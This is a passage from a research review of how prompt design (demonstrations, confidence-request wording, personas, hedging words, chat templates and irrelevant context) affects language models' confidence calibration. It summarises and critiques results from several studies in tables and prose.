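| Gemma 4 E4B | Random | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Similar | 18.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
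| Qwen3.5-9B | Similar | 8.3 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar | 10.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

CalibFormer had the lowest average in every row, but temperature scaling achieved between half and nine-tenths of that improvement. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the demonstrations as a validation set rather than from the trained network. A version of CalibFormer that received only the top probability and the record of right and wrong predictions did almost as well as the full one, with an ECE of 5.47% against 5.41%.

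Temperature scaling worked far better here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, probably because the models made different errors. Dhar and colleagues describe modern models as generally overconfident, and a single temperature can correct confidence that is consistently too high or too low. By contrast, LLaMA's base models were sometimes underconfident and were still learning the answer format.

Corrections of this kind can also make calibration worse when it is already good. On the product reviews with similar examples, CalibFormer raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 4.3% to 6.3%. The method is limited to classification, where each demonstration has a clear label to compare with the prediction. But it does give a reason to use longer prompts, because every method that used demonstrations to correct confidence improved as their number grew, even though the extra demonstrations barely improved the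 models' own calibration.

### Demonstrations for stated confidence

The results so far concern answer probabilities. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested whether examples also help a model state its confidence as a number. They asked each model, before it answered a question, how likely it was to answer correctly. They then sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share that were correct to estimate the true chance. Their version of the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and this share.

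Yang and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that contained three examples from the task's own training set. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA contains factual questions. The last column shows the score a model would get by always stating its average accuracy on the task. This score can be calculated from the accuracies and random baselines that Yang and colleagues report.

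| Task | Model | No examples | Three examples | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| TriviaQA | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.192 |
| TriviaQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.158 |

The examples helped all three models on GSM8K, by at most 0.003, and hurt all three on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-8B lost 0.027. The models also had little to learn on GSM8K, since they got 93% to 96% of it right and could do well by always stating high confidence. Even with examples, Olmo and Qwen did slightly worse on GSM8K than a constant confidence would have.

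TriviaQA is harder, and three examples can't easily make up for that. The models got between 49% and 65% of the questions right, and good confidence scores depend on distinguishing the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Three examples can show how hard the questions are in general or how to format a number, but they give little information about whether the model will answer the next one correctly. gpt-oss-20b beat the constant on both tasks with and without examples, which suggests that the model mattered more than the demonstrations.

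### Confident style and unrelated questions

None of these experiments isolates whether a confident or hesitant style in the demonstrations carries over to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning demonstrations end with an unhedged "So, the answer is: C", and models given them were overconfident, but no version of the prompt used a more doubtful ending. Yang and colleagues took their examples from the same task as the test questions, so any effect could come from information about the task as easily as from copying the examples' style.

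A clean test would vary only the style of the demonstrations and keep the facts fixed. For instance, a prompt could contain ten correctly answered geography questions in one of three versions: "It's definitely Lima", "It's Lima" or "I think it's Lima, but I'm not sure". The model would then answer chemistry questions. If it only imitates the style, its accuracy and answer probabilities should be the same across the three versions.

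The same design works for numbers, with 60% confidence on every demonstration in one version and 95% in another. The model may well copy the number it is shown, as strong models may have done with the 25% they often stated in *Confidence Bench*. A third version could give high confidence to the demonstrations with right answers and low confidence to those with wrong ones. If AUROC then rose on the chemistry questions, the model would have learned to state higher confidence when its answer is more likely to be right, which it can't learn from demonstrations that are all confident or all cautious.

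## Experiments with the wording of the prompt

Besides adding demonstrations, a developer can change how the prompt asks for confidence, the role it assigns the model, and the certainty words it contains. Changing the request or the role mostly affects the numerical confidence the model states. Certainty words placed directly before an answer can also change the answer and its probability.

### Percentages, decimals and verbal categories

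Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much confidence varies when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and open-weight models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. To measure stated confidence, they had the model answer a question and then asked how sure it was. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the stated confidence across wordings.

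Rewording the request for an answer in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", gave an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Rewording the request for confidence in seven ways gave 8.7 points. Some difference between the two figures was likely, because the comparison of answer requests kept only wordings that led to equivalent answers, so the model received almost the same text when it had to state its confidence.

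The seven requests for confidence varied three features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 1, 0% to 100%, or 0 to 10 |
| Term | "probability", "confidence" or "certainty" |
| Verbal categories | 13 expressions from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", as a plain list or as lettered options |

Changing the scale or the term had less effect than switching to verbal categories. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were the least stable, especially with lettered options.

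Part of the 8.7 points comes from converting words into numbers. "Almost Certain", the strongest expression, counts as 0.95, so a model that gives the strongest possible reply every time (full confidence on the five numerical requests and "Almost Certain" on the two verbal ones) still has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The "certainty" prompt also uses a scale of 0 to 10, while the "confidence" prompt uses 0 to 1, so a difference between them could come from the term or the scale.

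Stated confidence can swing widely on individual questions even when the average change is small. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings of the answer request, but stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five.

Stable confidence can also be badly calibrated, since a model that always states 95% is stable regardless of its accuracy. On PopQA, one of the four question sets, rewording the answer request changed stated confidence by only about 2 points, but the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61.

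*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that small instruction-tuned models remained overconfident when the confidence scale in the prompt changed. The models were tested on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. One prompt asked for confidence as a decimal and gave 0.8 as an example, while the other asked for a percentage and gave 75%. The table shows the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

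| Model | Accuracy | Gap with decimals | Gap with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | +78.4 | +77.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | +60.0 | +31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | +67.3 | +64.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | +70.7 | +70.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | +60.8 | +70.0 |

Mistral-7B's gap was close to the maximum of 72.5 points, which it would have reached by stating 100% every time. Llama-3.2-3B's gap seems to drop greatly with percentages, but only one version of its question prompt produced enough readable percentages, while three produced enough readable decimals. The drop may therefore reflect the choice of prompts.

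On MMLU-Pro, most of these models' answer probabilities were far better calibrated than their stated confidence. For Mistral-7B, ECE was 0.125 with answer probabilities and 0.707 with stated confidence. For Gemma-3-4B, both were poorly calibrated, at 0.497 and 0.783. On four easier tests, neither measure was consistently better. The extreme overconfidence on MMLU-Pro therefore came partly from how the models stated their confidence, and changing the format of the stated number did little to correct it.

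### Replies that software can't read

Asking a model for its confidence only helps if the reply contains a number that can be used. Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the wording of the question, kept the request for confidence the same, and measured how often software could read a number from the reply. For Mistral-7B, the wording of the question had a very large effect. The table gives the share of readable replies.

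| Task | Plain instruction, decimal | Plain instruction, percentage | No explicit instruction, decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.2% | 32.4% | 98.8% |
| Inference between texts (MNLI) | 4.6% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.6% | 10.0% | 99.4% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 20.6% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 64.2% | 95.2% |

On the last two tasks, the plain instruction told the model to answer "with only the letter of the correct option". Mistral-7B may have kept following that instruction when the next message asked for its confidence as a number. This explanation is untested, but it would mean that an instruction about the answer's format can carry over to the confidence request.

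With one question wording, Mistral-7B almost never gave readable replies on some tasks. Averaging across wordings would hide this by giving a moderate share of readable replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore excluded from their calibration averages any combination of model, task and wording with fewer than 80% readable replies.

Wording can also interfere with the scoring of the answers. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, the five models' average accuracy appeared to drop from 80% to 14%. The scoring software checked for the correct letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, and the models often put it elsewhere. Scoring the same replies with a better rule gave 76%. If the models had stated 90% confidence throughout, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 76 points under the faulty rule, compared with 14 under the better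 one.

The position of the instruction also affects accuracy. When models had to classify a short text, moving the instruction away from that text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points for all five models, on both news topics and film reviews. On the two reasoning tests, the same change raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. Researchers who compare ways of asking a model for its confidence should therefore keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

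In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, larger models were not reliably less sensitive to wording. Xia and colleagues found that larger models gave more stable confidence. The two findings are compatible because the audit compared swings in accuracy among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Xia and colleagues compared stated confidence across a much wider range of sizes.

### Asking for reasoning or several guesses

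Some requests require more work from the model before it states a number. Xiong and colleagues compared a plain request with four alternatives:

- The model reasons step by step, then gives an answer and its confidence.
- The model gives its confidence in each step, and the researchers multiply these values.
- The model lists several possible answers with a probability for each.
- The model answers in one session and judges that answer in a separate one.

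These requests could reduce overconfidence, but the benefit shrank as models became more capable, and no method was consistently best. It was also easier to reduce calibration error than to improve how well confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. For example, the multiplication method lowers confidence by arithmetic alone, since five steps at 95% confidence give a total of 77%. This can improve an overconfident model's ECE even if the new scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

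*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as baselines for a new training method. The table shows results on TriviaQA.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.631 | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.627 | 0.307 | 0.638 |
| Several guesses | 0.602 | 0.161 | 0.667 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.622 | 0.113 | 0.821 |

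Asking for several guesses more than halved ECE but lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Calibration probably improved partly because naming alternatives makes it harder to assign 95% to a single answer. Stated confidence fell, and it also distinguished correct from incorrect answers better, as measured by AUROC.

Even so, counting how often the model repeated an answer did better on both measures. Llama-3-8B's answers therefore contained information about its uncertainty that was largely missing from its stated confidence, however the request was worded.

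### Asking for confidence without an answer

Writing an answer may itself make a model more confident. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this effect with answer-free confidence estimation. They asked the model to answer ten questions in one prompt. In a separate prompt, they showed it the same questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without having it answer them.

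The experiments tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high-school, college and expert level. In a control, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it got right. The table shows ECE in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Model | Plain request for each question | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answers |
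|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

(The paper swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o, so the values here come from its results for each subject and level. The 58% reduction that it credits to GPT-4o belongs to Claude. GPT-4o's ECE fell by 43%.)

The fairest comparison is between the two methods that estimate a score out of ten. Leaving out the answers helped Claude and Llama a great deal but GPT-4o much less.

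The method sometimes made calibration worse on easy questions. Llama's ECE on college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. It answered 90% of those questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 10 points, and at least 7 must have come from underconfidence. Claude's ECE on the same subject rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Part of the benefit on hard questions therefore probably comes from lowering confidence in general. But GPT-4o's estimates also followed the difficulty of the questions more closely without the answers, which a uniform reduction in confidence wouldn't achieve.

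The method can also overshoot on hard questions. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time. Its average confidence was 78% when it answered in groups of ten and then estimated its score, but 25% when it estimated without answering. It went from 42 points of overconfidence to 11 points of underconfidence. (The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free estimate, which can't be right if the other figures are.)

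These are changes in calibration for whole groups of questions. An estimate that six out of ten answers are correct may be exactly right, but a developer would still need confidence values for individual questions to decide which answers to check.

### Experts, laypeople and demographic personas

Xu and colleagues also used their method to test personas. They told the models to act as an expert in the subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person, then to answer the questions and separately estimate a score. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laypeople, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama and GPT-4o also gave low estimates when acting as a randomly chosen person, while Claude's were closer to its accuracy.

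Demographic personas also affected confidence. Llama and Claude became underconfident with every gender, race and age persona. Their confidence estimates were lower with female personas than with male ones, and lower with personas aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than with those in between. GPT-4o's estimates differed little between groups. The paper contradicts itself about race. It reports in the introduction that Asian personas were more confident than others, but in the conclusion it lists them among the personas that made most models underconfident.

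An estimate made in character could be a forecast of the persona's score or of the model's own. A low number could be sensible for a layperson, who would probably do badly on expert-level chemistry, but it is a poor forecast for the model, which doesn't answer less accurately in character. The expert and lay personas may therefore have changed whose score the model was predicting without changing its assessment of its own answers. This is a weaker defence of the differences between demographic personas, because being a woman has no bearing on how many physics questions someone can answer.

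Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between a "confident" and a "cautious" role. The two results are compatible, for several reasons:

- "Confident" and "cautious" describe a manner, whereas "expert" and "layperson" also suggest different levels of knowledge.
- Xiong and colleagues' standard requests asked for confidence together with an answer. Xu and colleagues asked for it without one, so the persona may have had more influence on the number.
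- The models that Xiong and colleagues used date from 2023 or earlier, and their stated confidence mostly lay between 80% and 100%, which left little room for a confident role to raise it.

Neither comparison shows that a role changes answer probabilities. To find out which difference matters most, researchers could give one model all five roles, ask for its confidence with and without an answer, and record its answer probabilities.

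### Averaging over cautious and confident prompts

Instructions can target the confidence number more directly than a role does. *SteerConf* (2025) asks each question under five prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) quotes their wording. The very cautious prompt tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers", and the very confident one asks for high confidence on almost all of them. The milder cautious prompt only warns against being wrong with high confidence.

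*SteerConf* then combines the average of the five confidence values with measures of how closely the values agree and how often the answers agree. It uses the result to choose one of the five answers. If the prompts produce confidence values of 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 95%, the average is 80%, and disagreement among the values or the answers is a reason to trust the answer less.

A lower number after the very cautious prompt mainly shows that the model followed the instruction. How much the drop varies between questions is more informative. If caution lowers confidence from 95% to 90% on one question but from 95% to 40% on another, the second answer is probably less secure. If the drop were the same on every question, averaging would only shift all confidence values by the same amount, which can improve ECE but not AUROC.

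Some of the benefit could also come from asking the question five times. Agreement among repeated answers gave Llama-3-8B an AUROC of 0.821 on TriviaQA without any instruction to be cautious. A fair test would therefore compare the cautious and confident wordings with five runs of one neutral prompt.

### Certainty words before the answer

Certainty words can also appear in the prompt as the beginning of an answer for the model to complete. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, inserted 50 expressions this way. For example, the prompt might ask for the capital of France and continue "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's". They used questions from trivia, Google searches, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and a set about capital cities.

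GPT-3 answered 47% of the questions correctly after expressions of low certainty and 40% after expressions of high certainty. The gap was 17 percentage points for capital cities. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on other models, and the table shows accuracy by type of expression.

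| Model | After boosters | After hedges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% |

Prompts with hedges did better in every model except the smallest. The difference was 7.6 points for Davinci and 2.9 for GPT-4, so it may be even smaller in current models.

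Hedges did better than boosters, but not always better than a plain prompt. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 63% right with no inserted expression, compared with 56% after the "double check" wording. A few expressions did better than the plain prompt, including "Online says it's", which reached 66%. In general, phrases that named or implied a source helped more than those that didn't.

Factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true, caused most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3 named only 14% of capital cities correctly after "We realize it's", but got a perfect score with many other expressions. This is possibly because people often follow "we realize it's" with a word like "difficult" or "late" rather than a name. GPT-3 may have been able to name the capital but continued a different kind of sentence.

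The expressions had a smaller effect on answer probabilities. When GPT-3 answered a TriviaQA question correctly, it gave the right answer an average probability of 53% after low-certainty wording and 55% after high-certainty wording. The difference was 3 points on the Google searches and 4 points on the *Jeopardy!* questions. Low-certainty wording also spread probability more evenly among the remaining options, and accuracy across all questions rose. Lower confidence and higher accuracy would reduce overconfidence, but these averages leave out wrong answers, so they don't establish that calibration improved.

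Zhou and colleagues also added percentages of certainty to the prompt. With "I'm 90% sure it's" in the prompt, GPT-3 got 57% of TriviaQA questions right. They call this poor calibration, but the prompt's writer chose the 90%, so it doesn't measure the model's own confidence. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated certainty was between 70% and 90%, and fell when it was 100%.

### An explanation from pretraining text

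Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had learned where people use certainty words. They searched the part of a widely used training dataset that contains posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The table shows how often two kinds of expression appeared per million words.

| Expressions | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
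| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who answer often hedge to be polite. A prompt with "I'm sure" may therefore resemble a post by someone who doesn't know the answer. Similarly, only 3 of 100 sampled uses of "100%" expressed complete certainty, while 44 involved a negation, such as "not always 100% reliable".

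In this version of the imitation account, the model copies the situation in which a phrase usually appears, so a confident phrase can lead to worse answers. The evidence is suggestive but only correlational. It also doesn't directly explain the largest effect, because "I'm sure" and "It must be" contain no factive verbs. A direct test would be to train two small models, one on text in which askers use most of the certainty words and one on text in which answerers do.

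### "Possibly" and "certainly"

A later experiment measured calibration itself. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, gave open-weight models complete statements about facts, one for each possible answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". If ℓᵢ is the log-probability of the statement with answer i, the model's confidence in that answer is

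exp(ℓᵢ) / sum over j of exp(ℓⱼ)

They then added "possibly" or "certainly" to all the statements, or put a phrase such as "I'm 50% confident that" in front of them. As with logits, confidence depends only on the differences between the statements' log-probabilities, so an added word affects confidence only if it changes those differences. With two options, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

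Inserting the word "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than inserting percentages, which had smaller effects that varied more between models. Kissling and colleagues suggest that models respond less reliably to phrases such as "I'm 0% confident" because these phrases are rarer in training text. The models were mostly overconfident, so a word that lowered their confidence would improve calibration.

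Surprisingly, "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, so a word that expresses certainty can make a model's probabilities less extreme. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that models don't take certainty words literally. However, Zhou and colleagues mainly showed that these words led to more wrong answers, while Kissling and colleagues measured how well answer probabilities matched accuracy. The same word could lower both accuracy and calibration error.

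Rephrasing the whole statement and combining the results worked more reliably. Kissling and colleagues used five paraphrases, added up the model's confidence in its final answer across the paraphrases that produced that answer, and divided by five. If only two paraphrases produce the final answer, each with 90% confidence, the combined confidence is 36%. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, this lowered calibration error, measured with equal-mass bins, from 0.193 to 0.053. Confidence was based on answer probabilities, so the change in calibration doesn't depend on how readily the model writes a particular number.

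### Medical questions with missing information

An experiment with 500 medical exam questions tested the effects of adding wording that made the clinical situation sound ambiguous and of removing the correct option. As uncertainty increased, the models' accuracy fell but their confidence didn't adjust to match, so confident errors became more common. Models also differed widely in how often they declined to answer when no option was right.

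If a prompt sounds uncertain but still contains all the clinical facts, a model that knows the answer should stay as confident as before. If the correct option is missing, any option the model chooses is wrong, so its confidence in that choice should be close to zero. A general tendency to become less confident would help in the second case but could cause underconfidence in the first.

Giving a model an explicit option to reject the other answers helps, but not always. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of 100 unaltered medical questions correctly. The researchers then removed either the correct answer or the clinical context and added an option stating that no other answer was correct or that there wasn't enough information. The model chose this option 82 times out of 100 in one condition and 80 in the other, and otherwise picked a wrong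 answer.

In these two conditions, the prompt also included a hint that one of the options indicated a missing answer or missing information. The model therefore failed about one time in five even with a hint. Its choices also don't show how confident it was. To find out whether it detects missing information by itself, the researchers would have to either leave out the hint or include both the hint and the extra option in every condition.

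## Experiments that change the context but not the evidence

The cleanest prompt experiments give the model a finished answer or chain of reasoning and change only the text around it. The evidence stays the same, so new evidence can't explain a change in confidence. In these experiments, models were more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own, and in reasoning that followed irrelevant text. Whether they were also more overconfident depends on how often the answers were right.

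### Instruction tuning and the chat template

The chat template marks who wrote each part of a conversation, and without it a model has no turn of its own. Chat models are also instruction-tuned, so either the template or the tuning could cause poor calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separated the two by testing six open-weight models on MMLU in three versions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model with a plain-text prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with the chat template. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) for answer probabilities.

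| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, instruction tuning added 13.1 points of ECE and the template added another 2.7, while accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively. In the two Llama models, the template raised ECE about as much as the tuning did, but in Qwen3 4B it raised ECE by almost nothing. The prompts with and without the template also had slightly different instructions, so some of the template's small average effect could come from the wording.

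The paper describes scoring all four options, but these figures fit a calculation that scores only the chosen answer. With the template, Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 58.1% and a Brier score of 0.416. If all four options counted and their probabilities added up to 1, the Brier score couldn't exceed about 0.32 at that accuracy. If only the chosen answer counted, a model that gave nearly 100% to every answer it chose would score about 0.42, so Gemma was probably almost as overconfident as it could be.

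Tuning also hurt calibration more than the template did when the researchers asked the models for their confidence. Tuning added 11 to 18 points of ECE, depending on how they asked, and the template added 2 to 6.

### The same answer in the model's turn or the user's

The same study also compared models' confidence in an answer with the same answer placed in either the model's turn or the user's message. It did this for all four options of each question. The table gives averages for the six models, with the base models' ECE for comparison.

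| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in the model's turn | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's message | ECE, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | +15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Words | +26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

Confidence was higher in the model's turn for every model and every measure, by between 1.5 and 46 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with increases of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

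These results suggest that a developer can improve calibration without retraining by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking for confidence there. According to the paper, this restores calibration to about the base model's level. That holds for confidence in words, where ECE was lower than the base model's, and roughly holds for percentages. When confidence was measured by the probability of "True", ECE was still twice the base model's.

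The researchers call the effect an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as a sign that it was confident. In ordinary use, an outside judge could reasonably infer this, because these models' chosen answers are right about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for an option picked at random. But here the researchers had put the answers in the model's turn, including the three wrong ones. The position was therefore misleading, because it changed an answer's apparent author without changing the facts about the answer.

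The prompts for percentages and words also changed, from asking about "your answer" when the answer was in the model's turn to asking about "the answer" when it was in the user's message. The paper says that position is the only difference, but the word "your" could account for part of the effect. Testing both wordings in both positions would separate the effect of wording from that of position.

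### Whether the extra confidence is overconfidence

Only one of the four options is correct, so a well-calibrated model's confidence would average 25% across all four. The average probability of "True" was about 34% when the option appeared in the user's message and 50% when it appeared in the model's turn. Both averages are too high, so almost any general rise in confidence would worsen ECE, and almost any general drop would look like an improvement.

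This matters because in practice a model usually judges only the answer it chose. Suppose that answer is right 73% of the time, and the model gives it 60% confidence when it appears in the user's message and 76% when it appears in the model's own turn. The model is better calibrated in its own turn, where its confidence is 3 points above its accuracy rather than 13 points below, even if the user's message gives better results in the test with all four options.

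This objection applies less to the study's other tests, in which the model judged a single answer without a list of options. These tests covered GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and an open-ended version of MMLU. ECE was again higher in the model's turn, by 6 to 18 points on average, depending on the test and the measure. On open-ended MMLU, stated percentages rose by 16.5 points and ECE by 14.8, so most of the extra confidence probably went to answers the model already rated too highly.

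The higher confidence is therefore overconfidence in most of these models, but the size of the effect varies. On GSM8K, for example, the position of the answer changed Qwen3 30B's ECE by at most 1.1 points. The remedy works by lowering confidence, so it could worsen calibration in a model that is already underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in *Confidence Bench*. The study also didn't measure AUROC, which a developer would need to judge how well confidence identifies the answers to check.

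### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

Long contexts often contain text that has nothing to do with the current question, such as old documents or finished tasks. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested how this affects five reasoning models. Each model solved problems presented alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays labelled "old data", and after an unrelated problem in the same chat. The table shows results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last two columns show how much shorter the reasoning was, in tokens, than when the model saw the problem alone.

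| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, after an earlier problem | Reasoning cut, after Shakespeare | Reasoning cut, after an earlier problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.7% | 16% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 82.1% | 83.8% | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 82.6% | 78.5% | 44% | 63% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 78.0% | 73.2% | 31% | 58% |
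| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | 72.5% | 66% | 58% |

The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, came when Gemini had an earlier problem in the chat, and its accuracy fell by less than one point. The largest reduction with text from Shakespeare's plays before the problem was 66%, for gpt-oss-120b, and its accuracy fell by almost 21 points. The harm from shorter reasoning therefore ranges from negligible to severe. On harder olympiad mathematics, all five models lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points of accuracy when the Shakespeare text came first. Mathematical lemmas and proofs had about the same effect as the plays on the two models tested.

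Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model found an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens without the added text and 698 with it, a drop of 12%. The rest of its reasoning, where it would normally check that answer, shrank by 36%.

To see whether the context itself suppressed these checks, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. They kept the earlier reasoning the same and varied only the amount of irrelevant text before the problem.

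| In the new 64 tokens | No added text | 128 added tokens | 16,000 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning ends | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| "But" appears | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| "Maybe" appears | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| "Alternatively" appears | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "Wait" appears | 11% | 10% | 5% |

Reasoning that ends early leaves less room for these words, which explains some but not all of their decline. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the words appeared only where the reasoning continued. "But" then appeared in 58% of those cases without added text (46 out of 79) and in 37% with 16,000 added tokens (20 out of 54).

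The checks that remained were also less effective. The team took reasoning that models had produced with Shakespeare's plays placed before the problem, and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the olympiad problems then rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context, and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it had reached when given only the problems.

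Telling gpt-oss-120b to use maximum effort made it reason for longer, but irrelevant text still cut its reasoning by 51%, the same share as without that instruction. Training Olmo-3-7B on examples with irrelevant text largely restored the length of its reasoning on MATH-500, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8% when an unrelated conversation of 32,000 tokens came before the problem.

### Confidence in the same reasoning

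Rodionov and colleagues also measured how confident Qwen3-32B was in identical reasoning. They again removed the last 64 tokens, then inserted a request to rate the partial solution on a ten-category scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table shows how often the model chose the top category on MATH-500.

| Where the reasoning came from | Rated alone | After 128 tokens | After 16,000 tokens | After an earlier problem |
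|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Problem after Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |

Irrelevant text had two opposite effects on how often the model gave the top rating. Reasoning produced after Shakespeare's plays was shorter, and when the model rated it without the plays in context, it gave the top rating 41.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for reasoning produced without them. When the model rated the same reasoning with the plays still in context, the share rose to 85.4%. In ordinary use, irrelevant text would be present during both reasoning and rating, so the share would rise from 62.0% to 85.4%.

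The increase conflicts with the narrow Bayesian account, and *From Evidence to Belief* found the opposite effect for irrelevant evidence. One possible reason is that Qwen3-32B was rating a nearly finished solution, and the added text was explicitly labeled as old. Irrelevant text presented as evidence may instead make a question seem harder to settle.

The jump from 62.0% to 90.4% corresponds to only a small change in average confidence. Qwen3-32B nearly always chose one of the top two categories, which cover 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. Counting each answer as the midpoint of its category gives a rise in average confidence from about 91% to 94%. When asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly wrote 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which raises the average by only about 0.05 points. That difference was statistically significant but would hardly matter to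 anyone using the number.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model became overconfident, because Rodionov and colleagues didn't compare its confidence with its accuracy. In their other tests, the much smaller Olmo-3-7B-Think got 95.2% of MATH-500 right, so Qwen3-32B probably does about as well. If it was right about 95% of the time, a rise in confidence from 91% to 94% would improve its calibration.

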